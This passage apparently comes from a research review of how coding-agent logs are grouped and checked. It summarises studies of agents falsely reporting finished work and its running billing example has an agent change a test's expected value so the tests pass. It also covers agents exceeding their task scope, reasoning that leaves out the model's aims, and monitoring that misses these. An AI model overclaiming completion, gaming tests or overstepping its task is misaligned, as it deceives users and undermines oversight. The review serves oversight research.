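| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | File reads, and commands that only search through the test files | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and commands that display pending changes, but no command that uploads them | No |
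| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect an automated test run, but none that opens a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |

Other unsupported claims were counts, such as "modified 39 files" after a handful of edits. The researchers think an agent may well have believed such statements. They don't draw conclusions about how common such claims are, because the model that judged most of them agreed poorly with the hand checks.

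The paper distinguishes claims about actions ("ran the tests") from claims about outcomes ("all tests pass"). To be supported, an action claim needs one matching entry in the log, while an outcome claim needs an action that verified the outcome. About a third of the 20,641 claims in the corpus were about outcomes.

A tick on a plan step is usually an outcome claim. Claude Code's documentation, for example, tells the agent to mark a task completed when it finishes successfully, so a tick beside "Fix the parser" means that the parser now works. An edit to the parser isn't enough to support it. In the billing example, the four ticks compare with the log as follows:

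| Ticked step | What would support the tick | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bug | A run in which the suspected code produces a wrong date | Only searches and reads (actions 1–3) |
| Write a failing test | A new test, then a run in which it fails | Neither |
| Fix the parser | A passing run after the last edit to the parser, with the tests unchanged | A passing run (action 11), but only after the agent changed an expected value (action 10) |
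| Run the tests | A test run | Three test runs, the last of which passes |

The log fully supports only the last tick. The tick beside "Fix the parser" is the most awkward, because a test run does pass after the edit. A checker that looked for any passing test run after the edit would accept the tick.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for judging how well an agent's actions fit its plan, includes a stricter checklist. When an agent claims to have verified something, the judge must find the tool call that would support the claim, confirm that it returned relevant data, and check that the data support the claim. A step counts as complete only if the agent performed every sub-task, retrieved the required data, validated its outputs before using them, and used the exact tool named in the plan. The tool requirement is debatable, since an agent that searches with a better tool than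 the one it announced has still done the search. The checklist also covers agents that keep refining the text of a command but never run it.

A scaffold can apply this kind of test before it accepts a tick. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a system that treats an agent's claim to have finished as only a proposal. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of three conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019, 21 cells in all. It claimed to be done after filling 8. A separate auditing component checked the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled. An agent without the auditor made some correct searches but left many cells blank and pasted a search query into one. This is a single published case, and few coding steps are as easy to audit as a spreadsheet with 21 required cells.

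### How often agents report unfinished work as finished

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false reports of completion without having to judge intent. They counted an agent as overclaiming when its final response reported work that its transcript contradicted. They gave twelve models five tasks that required reviewing a collection of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks.

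A program counted a file as touched if the agent's tool calls returned at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A judge model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap.

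By the researchers' counts, agents touched every file in 366 runs and concealed or failed to mention a gap in 622. If no agent in the complete runs mistakenly admitted a gap, 63% of the reviews that admitted no gap (622 of 988) were incomplete.

The reviews contained planted defects, so the researchers could also measure how many defects false claims hid. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew there was something left to check. Similarly, a step that an agent honestly leaves unticked can be more useful to a reader than a falsely ticked step on which the agent did more work.

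These rates come from demanding conditions. Smyth and colleagues designed large collections of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all tasks. But the prompts contained no pressure to hide anything, and most of the models ran in their developers' own coding tools.

Delegation adds a difficulty for groupings declared by the agent, because an agent that ticks a delegated step may be relying on the subagent's word. When the researchers required agents to hand parts of a review to subagents, more runs covered every file, but the agents did not disclose the gap in 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that the model can pass on subagents'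 claims to users without verifying them.

Advani found similar false claims in customer-service tasks. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, a simulated user could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this independent check may suppress false claims, though one such setting isn't enough to show it. In AppWorld, agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs where they recorded a status. That figure excludes two designs that always wrote "success", and it comes from older models such as GPT-4o.

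Developers notice some of these claims in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes across 20,574 sessions in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. In others, agents ignored a request to mark tasks done only after the developer had approved them. Because the 22.58% is a share of complaints, it can't be used to estimate how many reports are false, and a developer who believes a false tick has no reason to complain. Part of the data comes from the SWE-chat collection, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used.

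Tang and colleagues also report that complaints have become rarer overall, but misreporting makes up a growing share of them. This increase is statistically significant in the combined data but not within code editors or command-line tools separately. Command-line sessions have more complaints of this kind and became more common over the period, so a change in the mix of tools could explain part of the trend.

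Anthropic, which builds some of these models, also measures "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. It reports that Opus 5 misleads users about as often as recent Claude models, or less often, and is much better at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs, but it still gave misleading reports on 59% of them.

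Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic, and that OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

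Smyth and colleagues propose that this kind of training encourages false claims more generally. A long, tedious review takes many actions, but an agent can claim to have done it in one sentence. If graders can't tell the difference, training will reward the false claim as well as the real review. They didn't test this explanation, but it applies even more strongly to a tick, which takes less effort than a sentence.

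### Whether an agent can report its own aims

The case for using the agent's own steps as headings assumes that the agent has information about its aims and can pass it on. But what an agent writes about its aims is also generated text, and several lines of research cast doubt on how closely such text matches what produced the behaviour. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, for the finding that a model's stated reasoning can diverge from the process behind its answer. Chen and colleagues continued this work with reasoning models in 2025, and Smyth and colleagues summarise the problem as explanations that omit what drove an answer.

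More recently, Anthropic has tested particular models for "unfaithful thinking", meaning behaviour in a model's reasoning that would surprise, in an important way, someone who had read only the text meant for the user. In about 3,200 simulated investigations per model, a judge flagged significantly less of this in Opus 5 than in its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also used a model to summarise more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts, and found what it calls a surprising number in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning.

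The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 and compared it with earlier Claude models. In one test, the model had to continue a run in which an agent was already undermining safety research. The institute counted how often the model's reasoning and its output disagreed:

| Model | Reasoning and output disagreed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7% |
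| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15.6% |

The rates vary almost tenfold between models from one developer, so a reader can't assume that one model is as honest as another. The institute reports that all the models could distinguish its tests from real use when asked to, so they may behave differently outside them. The tests also differ greatly from ordinary coding tasks, where an agent usually has less to hide.

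Agreement between a model's reasoning and its output doesn't show that the reasoning is complete, since the model can leave the same consideration out of both. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, then had another model search these for material missing from the reasoning. The search found cases in which the model being studied treated its task as a graded test without mentioning this. Anthropic ran the search on an early version of Opus 5 and on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so the result shows that such omissions occur but not how often.

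If an agent were trying to satisfy a grader and its plan didn't mention this, the omission would matter a good deal to someone reading the plan. In the billing example, an agent that wants correct dates and one that only wants passing tests could have the same plan and take nearly all the same actions. Asking the agent why it changed the expected value would produce another explanation that might also leave out its aim. The user can still check the new value against the date on an original invoice without knowing why the agent changed it.

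## Actions that belong to no announced step

An *unplanned action* is one that matches no declared step. The billing-export run has four. The agent edited the dependency list (action 6), installed packages (action 7), changed the test's expected value (action 10) and committed its work (action 12). Each of the other eight actions fits "Find the bug", "Fix the parser" or "Run the tests", although binding by time puts one of them under the wrong heading.

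### Kinds of unplanned action

An agent can leave an action out of its plan for several reasons. The first three rows of this table come from the billing run, and the last two are further invented examples.

| Kind | Example | Why the plan doesn't list it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental repair | Editing the dependency list and installing packages (actions 6–7) | The agent discovered the missing package only when it ran the tests |
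| Follow-through | Committing the work (action 12) | This is a routine way to finish, so the agent may not list it as a step |
| Change to the meaning of the result | Changing the answer a test expects (action 10) | The agent had no obvious reason to consider it until two tests failed |
| Exploration | Reading another export's code to see how it handles dates | The agent can't know which files will help before it looks |
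| Work beyond the request | Redesigning the layout of the export | The agent expanded the task as it went |

The same action can be of different kinds depending on the circumstances. Installing packages is an incidental repair in the billing run, but *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of small tasks for coding agents, counts unrequested installations as violations of the environment's integrity. These violations also include switching to another version of the code, and they reached 53% on the benchmark's system tasks. A commit is usually harmless follow-through, but Tang and colleagues describe agents that committed work to the wrong branch.

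Action 10 stands out because it changes what a later test result means. If the test then passes, that shows only that the parser produces the date the agent wrote into the test. Installing a missing package or making a commit doesn't normally change what a test result means.

### Unplanned, unrequested and wrong

An action is unplanned if it falls outside the agent's plan, and unrequested if it falls outside what the user asked for. If the billing agent had declared a step called "Modernise the date module", its edits for that step would be planned but unrequested. Installing the missing package was unplanned, but a user who wants a tested fix would probably consider it part of the request. *Wink* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour in coding agents, defines "unrequested changes" by the user's instructions and intent, so an unrequested change would still count as one if the agent announced it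 first.

An unplanned action can also improve the work. In Liu and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote new tests, as the standard plan required, but they also frequently ran the project's existing tests, which was not part of the plan. The researchers judge this useful for writing better tests and checking patches, and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete.

Work beyond the request is harder to defend, though it may result from a misunderstanding. Tang and colleagues found that agents exceeded the stated scope in 10.2% of the episodes in which developers objected. Some agents treated a question as permission to change the code, and others used a narrow task as a reason to add infrastructure. In 39.29% of these episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted. Both figures come from episodes in which developers objected, so they don't measure how much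 overreach went unnoticed.

The wording of the request also affects how often an agent goes too far. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied harmless requests that might lead an agent to delete unrelated files or rewrite settings the user never mentioned. They ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. The agent went too far in 0.0% of scenarios with the statement and 17.1% without it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model they compared across agents. "Fix the date bug in the billing export" contains no such statement, so the agent has to infer whether it may alter a test or make a commit.

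### How plan scores count extra actions

Researchers who score agents against plans disagree about how much an extra action should lower the score. Oota and colleagues have a model judge plan adherence, and their prompt instructs it to ignore extra actions and retries unless they replace a declared step or prevent its completion. Their order check also allows other actions between steps. Both methods treat a plan as a list of required steps and leave the agent free to do other things along the way. An agent could complete every step, delete an unrelated folder and still get a full score.

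Liu and colleagues' phase fidelity score falls with each extra kind of work in a run, which makes sense only if the plan is also meant to set limits. One extra kind of work beside the four standard phases gives a score of 4/5, or 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that extra actions are "not necessarily negative" but say that they can be distracting. The score also depends on how complete the plan is. Running the project's existing tests lowered Devstral-small's fidelity under the standard plan, but it scored 1.00 when the researchers added those tests to the plan. It then solved slightly fewer tasks, which the researchers attribute to chance. DeepSeek-V3, which didn't usually run those tests, had a larger drop in solved tasks under the new plan, probably because the long test output distracted it from the bug. A useful unplanned action therefore doesn't necessarily belong in every agent's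 plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report an "emergent rate", the share of executed action types that appeared in no stated plan. In their corpus of real coding sessions it was 0.870. They warn against reading this as evidence that agents mostly improvise, because the rate reflects the difference in length between a median of six planned steps and a median of 59 actions as much as it reflects improvisation.

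The length difference could account for nearly all of it. If each planned step can match only one action, an agent that followed a six-step plan perfectly in 59 actions would leave 53 unmatched, a rate of 0.90. Counting this way assumes that a plan should list every action, which would make it as long as the log.

The billing run shows how differently these measures treat the same actions:

| Measure | Billing run | Same run without action 10 |
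|---|---|---|
| Adherence judge, from 0 to 3 | Probably 2 | Probably 2 |
| Phase fidelity, with all unplanned work as one kind | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Phase fidelity, with the environment repair, altered test and commit as separate kinds | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Share of actions left over when each planned step matches one action of its type | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The judge would probably give a 2 because the agent never wrote the failing test it had planned. Counting the altered test as a separate kind of work changes the fidelity score, but removing the commit would raise it by the same amount. None of these scores gives more weight to changing a test's answer than to installing a package.

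### Four ways to display an unplanned action

An interface can put an unplanned action under the step in progress, put it in a group for leftover actions, rely on the agent to add a step for it, or show it separately. This choice determines how much of action 10 a reader sees.

| Treatment | What the reader sees | What the reader doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| File it under the step in progress | One of eight items under "Run the tests", after opening the group | Any heading that mentions a change to a test |
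| Collect leftovers under "Other" | One of four items outside the plan, after opening the group | Its place between a failing test run and a passing one |
| Let the agent add a step | A heading such as "Update outdated test", if the agent adds one | Whether the test really was outdated |
| Show the action on its own | "Change the expected value in an existing test", between the two test runs | Why the agent changed it |

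Filing an action under the step in progress is what binding by time does, so the heading ends up covering work it doesn't describe.

An "Other" group separates the four unplanned actions from the rest, but its label gives the reader little reason to open it, and in a longer run it could become the largest group on the screen. The program must also decide which actions are left over. If it matches actions to steps by their wording, it might put action 10 under "Write a failing test", because the action edits a test. This would hide the altered test and fill the empty step that might have made the reader suspicious.

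Letting the agent add a step works best if it does so before acting. The research prototype Magentic-UI asks the user to approve a changed plan, so the user could object before the agent touched the test. Without approval, a new step can make a departure from the plan look like part of it. Oota and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to accept a valid revision and score the agent against its current plan. If the judge accepted "Update outdated test" as a valid revision, the agent would get credit for completing it. An interface can reduce this problem by marking which steps the agent added and when. But an agent may never list a small edit as a step.

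Showing an action on its own gives the reader the most direct view of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly recommend an interface that shows which executed steps have no planned counterpart. In the billing run, this would add four lines. At their emergent rate, about 51 actions in a session of 59 would have no planned counterpart, so following this advice literally would show the reader most of the log again.

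### Ranking by consequence

An interface can keep the list short by singling out the unplanned actions that matter most. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses a rubric in which a model judge gives an agent two separate scores from 1 to 10. The deviation score measures how far the agent's actions went past what the user asked for, and the consequence score measures how much those excess actions mattered.

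Scoring deviation separately from consequence matters for small edits. Lim and Neo also had a judge decide whether agents changed files when the user had only asked questions. A human reviewer disagreed with the judge in three of ten cases. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the reviewer considered immaterial. Lim and Neo kept the strict rule and counted the edits. With separate scores, such an edit could rate as a clear deviation with little consequence. Action 10 might be the reverse, a tiny step beyond the request that undermines the evidence that the bug is gone.

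A model would have to judge the consequences of each action, which takes time and can go wrong. A cheaper approach is to search the log for commands known to be dangerous. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for patterns that indicate irreversible commands:

- forced pushes, which can overwrite the shared copy of a project's history
- hard resets, which discard uncommitted changes
- recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it

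There were 1,148 matches among 355,942 actions (0.3%) in 5,851 sessions, or about one match for every five sessions. An interface could show each match on its own line, planned or not, without burdening the reader. Giving every unplanned action its own line would make the few that matter hard to find.

Most matches will still be false alarms, meaning that nothing went wrong. Tang and colleagues' collection includes nearly all of the same sessions and many others, but only 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse. Even if matching commands in the shared sessions caused all 11, fewer than 1 in 100 matches would have led to such an episode. The true share could be higher, because the episodes include only damage that a developer complained about, and the model's severity labels matched the human ones in only 64% of a sample.

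*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) gives an example of a false alarm. Two coding agents issued commands to delete tables from production databases, the live systems a company depends on. The tables were temporary ones that developers had just created and meant to rebuild, and a review found the deletions authorised and harmless. The alarm would still have been worth checking, because the agents could have deleted real data without anyone's approval.

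### What a pattern list misses

A pattern list checks the text of a command, which may not show what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which runs instructions stored in a file in the project. Depending on those instructions, the command may delete only files that the computer can regenerate, or it may delete the source code and the project's history. The paper proposes a system that runs each command first, then decides whether to approve it based on the observed effects and the user's request.

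Some serious actions also match none of the patterns. The hard-to-reverse episodes that Tang and colleagues describe include an agent finalising a release without confirmation and another downgrading core packages. Neither action necessarily involves a forced push, a hard reset or a recursive delete.

The list would miss action 10 too. Changing an expected value is an ordinary edit to one file that the user can undo in seconds. The harm comes from accepting the fix based on a test that no longer checks what it did before. Observing the command's effects might not help either, since the approval system looks for security-relevant effects such as deleted data or network access, and this command only changes one value.

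To catch this case, a developer could flag any existing test that the agent changes between a failing run and a passing one. The rule needs only the order of events in the log to catch action 10. It would also flag an agent that rightly corrected a wrong test, so the developer should present the flag as a reason to check the new value, not as an accusation of cheating.

The agent could produce the same false reassurance without changing a test, by editing the parser to return the expected date for the tested invoices and leaving every other date wrong. That edit would match the declared step "Fix the parser", so an interface that ranked only unplanned actions by consequence would leave it out.

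## What readers notice under each grouping

A user may overlook the altered test even if the interface gives it its own heading. To learn what people notice, researchers have shown them records of agents' work and asked what happened or whether the result was right.

A grouping can help a reader in several ways:

- **Speed:** the reader finds a particular action or fact quickly.
- **Understanding:** the reader can explain what the agent did and why a step failed.
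- **Error detection:** the reader rejects wrong results and accepts right ones. Both halves count, because a reader who rejects everything catches every error.
- **Calibrated confidence:** the reader is surer when right than when wrong.

Readers can find information quickly and still miss an error. In the billing-export run, a reader of the declared grouping could find out in seconds whether the tests passed, and could describe the agent's approach from the four headings. If asked whether the bug is gone, the same reader would probably say yes with some confidence. Folding actions under a heading saves time by hiding detail, which may include the error.

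### Looking things up

The clearest gains are in speed. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, an interface with several views of a run, including a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls and a timeline of where the time went. Eight participants answered questions about long research runs, such as which files the agent had produced. Each used AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They got 93% of the answers right with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, but with so few participants, a single score of 50% pulled the dashboard's average down considerably.

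The quiz included guidance on where to look, so the study mostly measured how fast people can look something up. AgentGUI also sorts events by type and time rather than by step or purpose, so the result provides little evidence about either declared or inferred groups.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a series of cards. Each card has a graph of the actions in one stretch of work, with failed actions in red, and totals for time and cost. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions. They saw half of the excerpts in VibeTrace and half as the plain log of the coding agent OpenCode. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 with the log.

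Whether this tests the agent's own plan or inferred groups depends on where VibeTrace's cards begin and end. Each card represents "a subtask or sub-agent execution". A subagent's work has clear limits because the scaffold records the handover, but the paper gives no rule for where a subtask begins and ends. The actions inside a card come from OpenCode's records, and Yan and colleagues wanted the display to rest on observable actions instead of the agent's narrative, so VibeTrace looks closer to an inferred grouping. If the subtasks come from the agent's task list, though, the cards partly reflect the agent's own plan.

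The comparison was also with an ungrouped log, so the cards, the graph and the colours all contributed to the gain. The questions covered what happened in a run, where an error was and what had caused it, so participants asked to locate an error already knew there was one. In the billing run, VibeTrace would presumably turn the failed test runs red, but the change to the expected value succeeded, so it would look like any other edit.

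### Errors that readers let through

In everyday use, nobody tells the reader that there is an error to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this situation in three studies of Magentic-UI, the prototype that binds actions to plan steps by dispatch. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents.

In the formative study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers counted how many completed attempts ended with a wrong result, excluding those that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

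| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one wrong pizza order, the agent wrote that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. A heading such as "Find the ticket prices" would fit whether the agent found the price or estimated it.

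Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the agent anyway.

Nine participants found the plans, screenshots and reasoning text wordy, repetitive or poorly divided into meaningful units. Magentic-UI already folded each finished step into a summary, so grouping the record by the agent's own plan did not by itself make it easy to review.

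### A flowchart, a cited answer and a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries of a finished run:

- **Flowchart** showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows, with links to screenshots.
- **Citation** explained the answer in a paragraph, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and then the assumptions it had made.

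The researchers wrote every summary by hand. If the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, they marked it complete in the summary too. Participants saw the task, the agent's answer, one summary and the full trace, and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also reply that there was too little information to tell, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

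| Summary | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement when the answer was right | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Readers were worst at spotting wrong answers with the most process-oriented summary and best with the most outcome-oriented one, which also took longest. The evidence is thin because the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, and each summary was tested on different tasks, so one set may have been harder.

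On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking put it first. Those eight put Flowchart last, and that placement matched the scores.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they might have followed a similar process themselves.

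A sensible plan is weak evidence that a run succeeded, because it only states what the agent intends to do. A capable model can write one for almost any familiar task, including one that it then gets wrong. The plan would be stronger evidence if failed runs usually had bad plans. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of all runs succeed, and that 95% of successful runs and 90% of failed runs have a sensible plan. Seeing a sensible plan should then raise a reader's estimate of success from 60% to about 61%, which doesn't justify moving from "possibly right" to "right".

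Half of the same participants cited the agent's process when they correctly found an error or a gap. One noticed from the flow of decisions that the agent had never checked whether a hike's reviewer had a child. An overview can expose a missing or strange step, but it helps much less when the agent did the right step badly, because the summary reads the same whether the step was done well or badly.

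Tidy plan headings therefore encourage the mistake these six participants made. The billing agent's four steps are a standard repair, and a reader who approves of the sequence may not look further. The empty step is the best clue on the screen, if the interface shows it as empty.

Inferred headings have the same problem. The researchers drew Flowchart after the run, so it is closer to an inferred grouping than to the agent's own plan, although they followed the agent's trace. The headings "Locate the bug", "First fix" and "Repair the environment" also describe a reasonable process. An inferred grouping helps here only if one of its labels describes something a reader would question, such as a change to a test's expected value.

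### More confidence without more errors found

The final interface kept the Magentic-UI trace and added the checklist of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. In the controlled study, 12 new participants each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use a browser and had a soft limit of five minutes per run.

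Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
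| Time, when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The speed gain of 0.65 applies only to the errors that participants caught, and its interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence is the only one that excludes zero, and it barely does.

Participants were slightly more accurate with the new interface because they rejected fewer correct answers, not because they caught more wrong ones. They made 48 judgements with each display, and got 35 right with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The paper's averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

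Confidence became less informative as well:

| Judgement | Confidence with ordinary trace | Confidence with new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were about 1.4 points more confident when it was right. With the new interface that gap disappeared, so their confidence no longer indicated whether the answer was right.

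The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to missed errors, because a column of them is easy to scan and some were false where the agent's trace was false. One participant complained that a tick seems "100% confident". People also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in daily life, so readers could do worse with both displays in ordinary use.

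### Trusting a plan before the work begins

An agent that announces its steps lets the user judge them in advance. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how well people do this. In a simulation, 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, for six everyday tasks such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions, some could do both and some could do neither.

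For each task, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers called an answer *calibrated* if the participant trusted a plan that experts had rated 5 out of 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. Half of all answers were calibrated, whether or not participants could edit the plan.

On the three tasks where the assistant's original plan was flawed, the calibrated share was between 0.03 and 0.27, depending on the task and the condition. On the three with a correct plan, it was between 0.75 and 0.97. The gap arose because participants mostly trusted the plans whether or not they were correct. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% trusted the flawed ones and about 87% trusted the correct ones, averaged over the tasks.

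In the currency task, the plan had a flaw in a step that looked sensible. The user wanted two trades, and the plan put both into that one step. The assistant took only one action per step, so it missed a trade every time, yet 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. The measure is harsh on another task, a credit card payment. Experts rated that plan 3 out of 5, but trusting it was reasonable because the assistant still succeeded more than 70% of the time without edits.

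Editing helped less than He and colleagues had expected. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 did so at least once. They improved the currency plan slightly, but they made the three correct plans worse, lowering their ratings from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Taking part in both planning and execution also increased participants' mental load.

A correct plan didn't guarantee correct work either. For a trip to Japan, the plan was right, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3–6% of runs where users couldn't correct its actions and 22–23% where they could. The plan would have provided accurate headings whether the run succeeded or failed.

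### What developers rely on in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards and described shortcuts that made it manageable.

Five developers habitually treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent did. One of them reads the plan, objects to anything they dislike, and ignores what happens in between. The developers put a lot of effort into drafting plans with agents, which may make the finished plan feel more like a record than a forecast. Oota and colleagues found in tests that the plan is a poor record when nothing makes the agent follow it.

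Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct, though some developers recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests. A reviewer who used both shortcuts would accept the billing run and miss the altered test, because the run has a sensible plan, four ticks and a final test run that passes.

People also scan the agent's work. One developer compares it with the agent's reasoning and is satisfied if the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". Using the agent's steps as headings makes this comparison easy, but it only shows whether the work matches the reasoning. Another developer gives the same prompt to two agents and is more confident if they produce similar reports.

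The interviews show what people do but don't measure how often it goes wrong. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues think is why they seldom needed to watch them. An agent's plan may be a worse guide to what it did on longer tasks.

Yan and colleagues found more suspicion when they interviewed eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers, all regular users of coding agents, for the design of VibeTrace. The interviewees wanted to see how the agent had divided up the task, but they questioned the reliability of summaries that the agent wrote, because these often describe actions without evidence that a reader can check. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the habit of relying on plans, since someone may distrust an agent's account of its work in general and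 still rely on a short plan that they helped to write. It may also be easier to express doubt in an interview than to act on it at the end of a long day.

*Hedwig* (2026), a project on how much independence coding agents should have, surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs passing review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. If an interface treats the end of each group as a milestone, the group boundaries determine when these users look. In the billing run, binding by time would put no milestone between actions 5 and 12. A grouping with a boundary after the altered test would prompt the user to look before the commit.

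### The comparison still to make

None of these studies shows readers the same run under a declared grouping and under an inferred one. Each can stand in for part of that comparison:

| Study | What readers compared | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two interfaces that sort events by type and time | How much layout alone speeds up lookups |
| Yan and colleagues | Cards and a plain log | The benefit of grouping a log at all |
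| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, probes | Three summaries made by hand | The effect of showing process or outcome |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, controlled study | Plan steps with and without a linked checklist | The effect of ticks and links added to a declared grouping |
| He and colleagues | Different degrees of control over a plan and its execution | How well people judge announced steps |

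A direct experiment could start with a set of recorded runs, half of them acceptable and half faulty. The faults should differ in kind: a step that the agent ticked but never did, an unplanned action that undermines the result, and a mistake inside a step that otherwise matches its heading. Since labels and boundaries can come from different sources, each run would need four versions:

| | Agent's labels | Second model's labels |
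|---|---|---|
| **Boundaries from the agent's status marks** | Declared steps, bound by time | The agent's divisions, named by the second model |
| **Boundaries from the second model** | Declared steps, with actions assigned by the second model | Fully inferred groups |

The four versions should have similar numbers of headings and amounts of text, or a difference in results might only reflect length. They should also leave out ticks, at least at first, because ticks alone can affect confidence. Each reader would see a given run only once, decide whether to accept the result, point to any problem, and rate their confidence.

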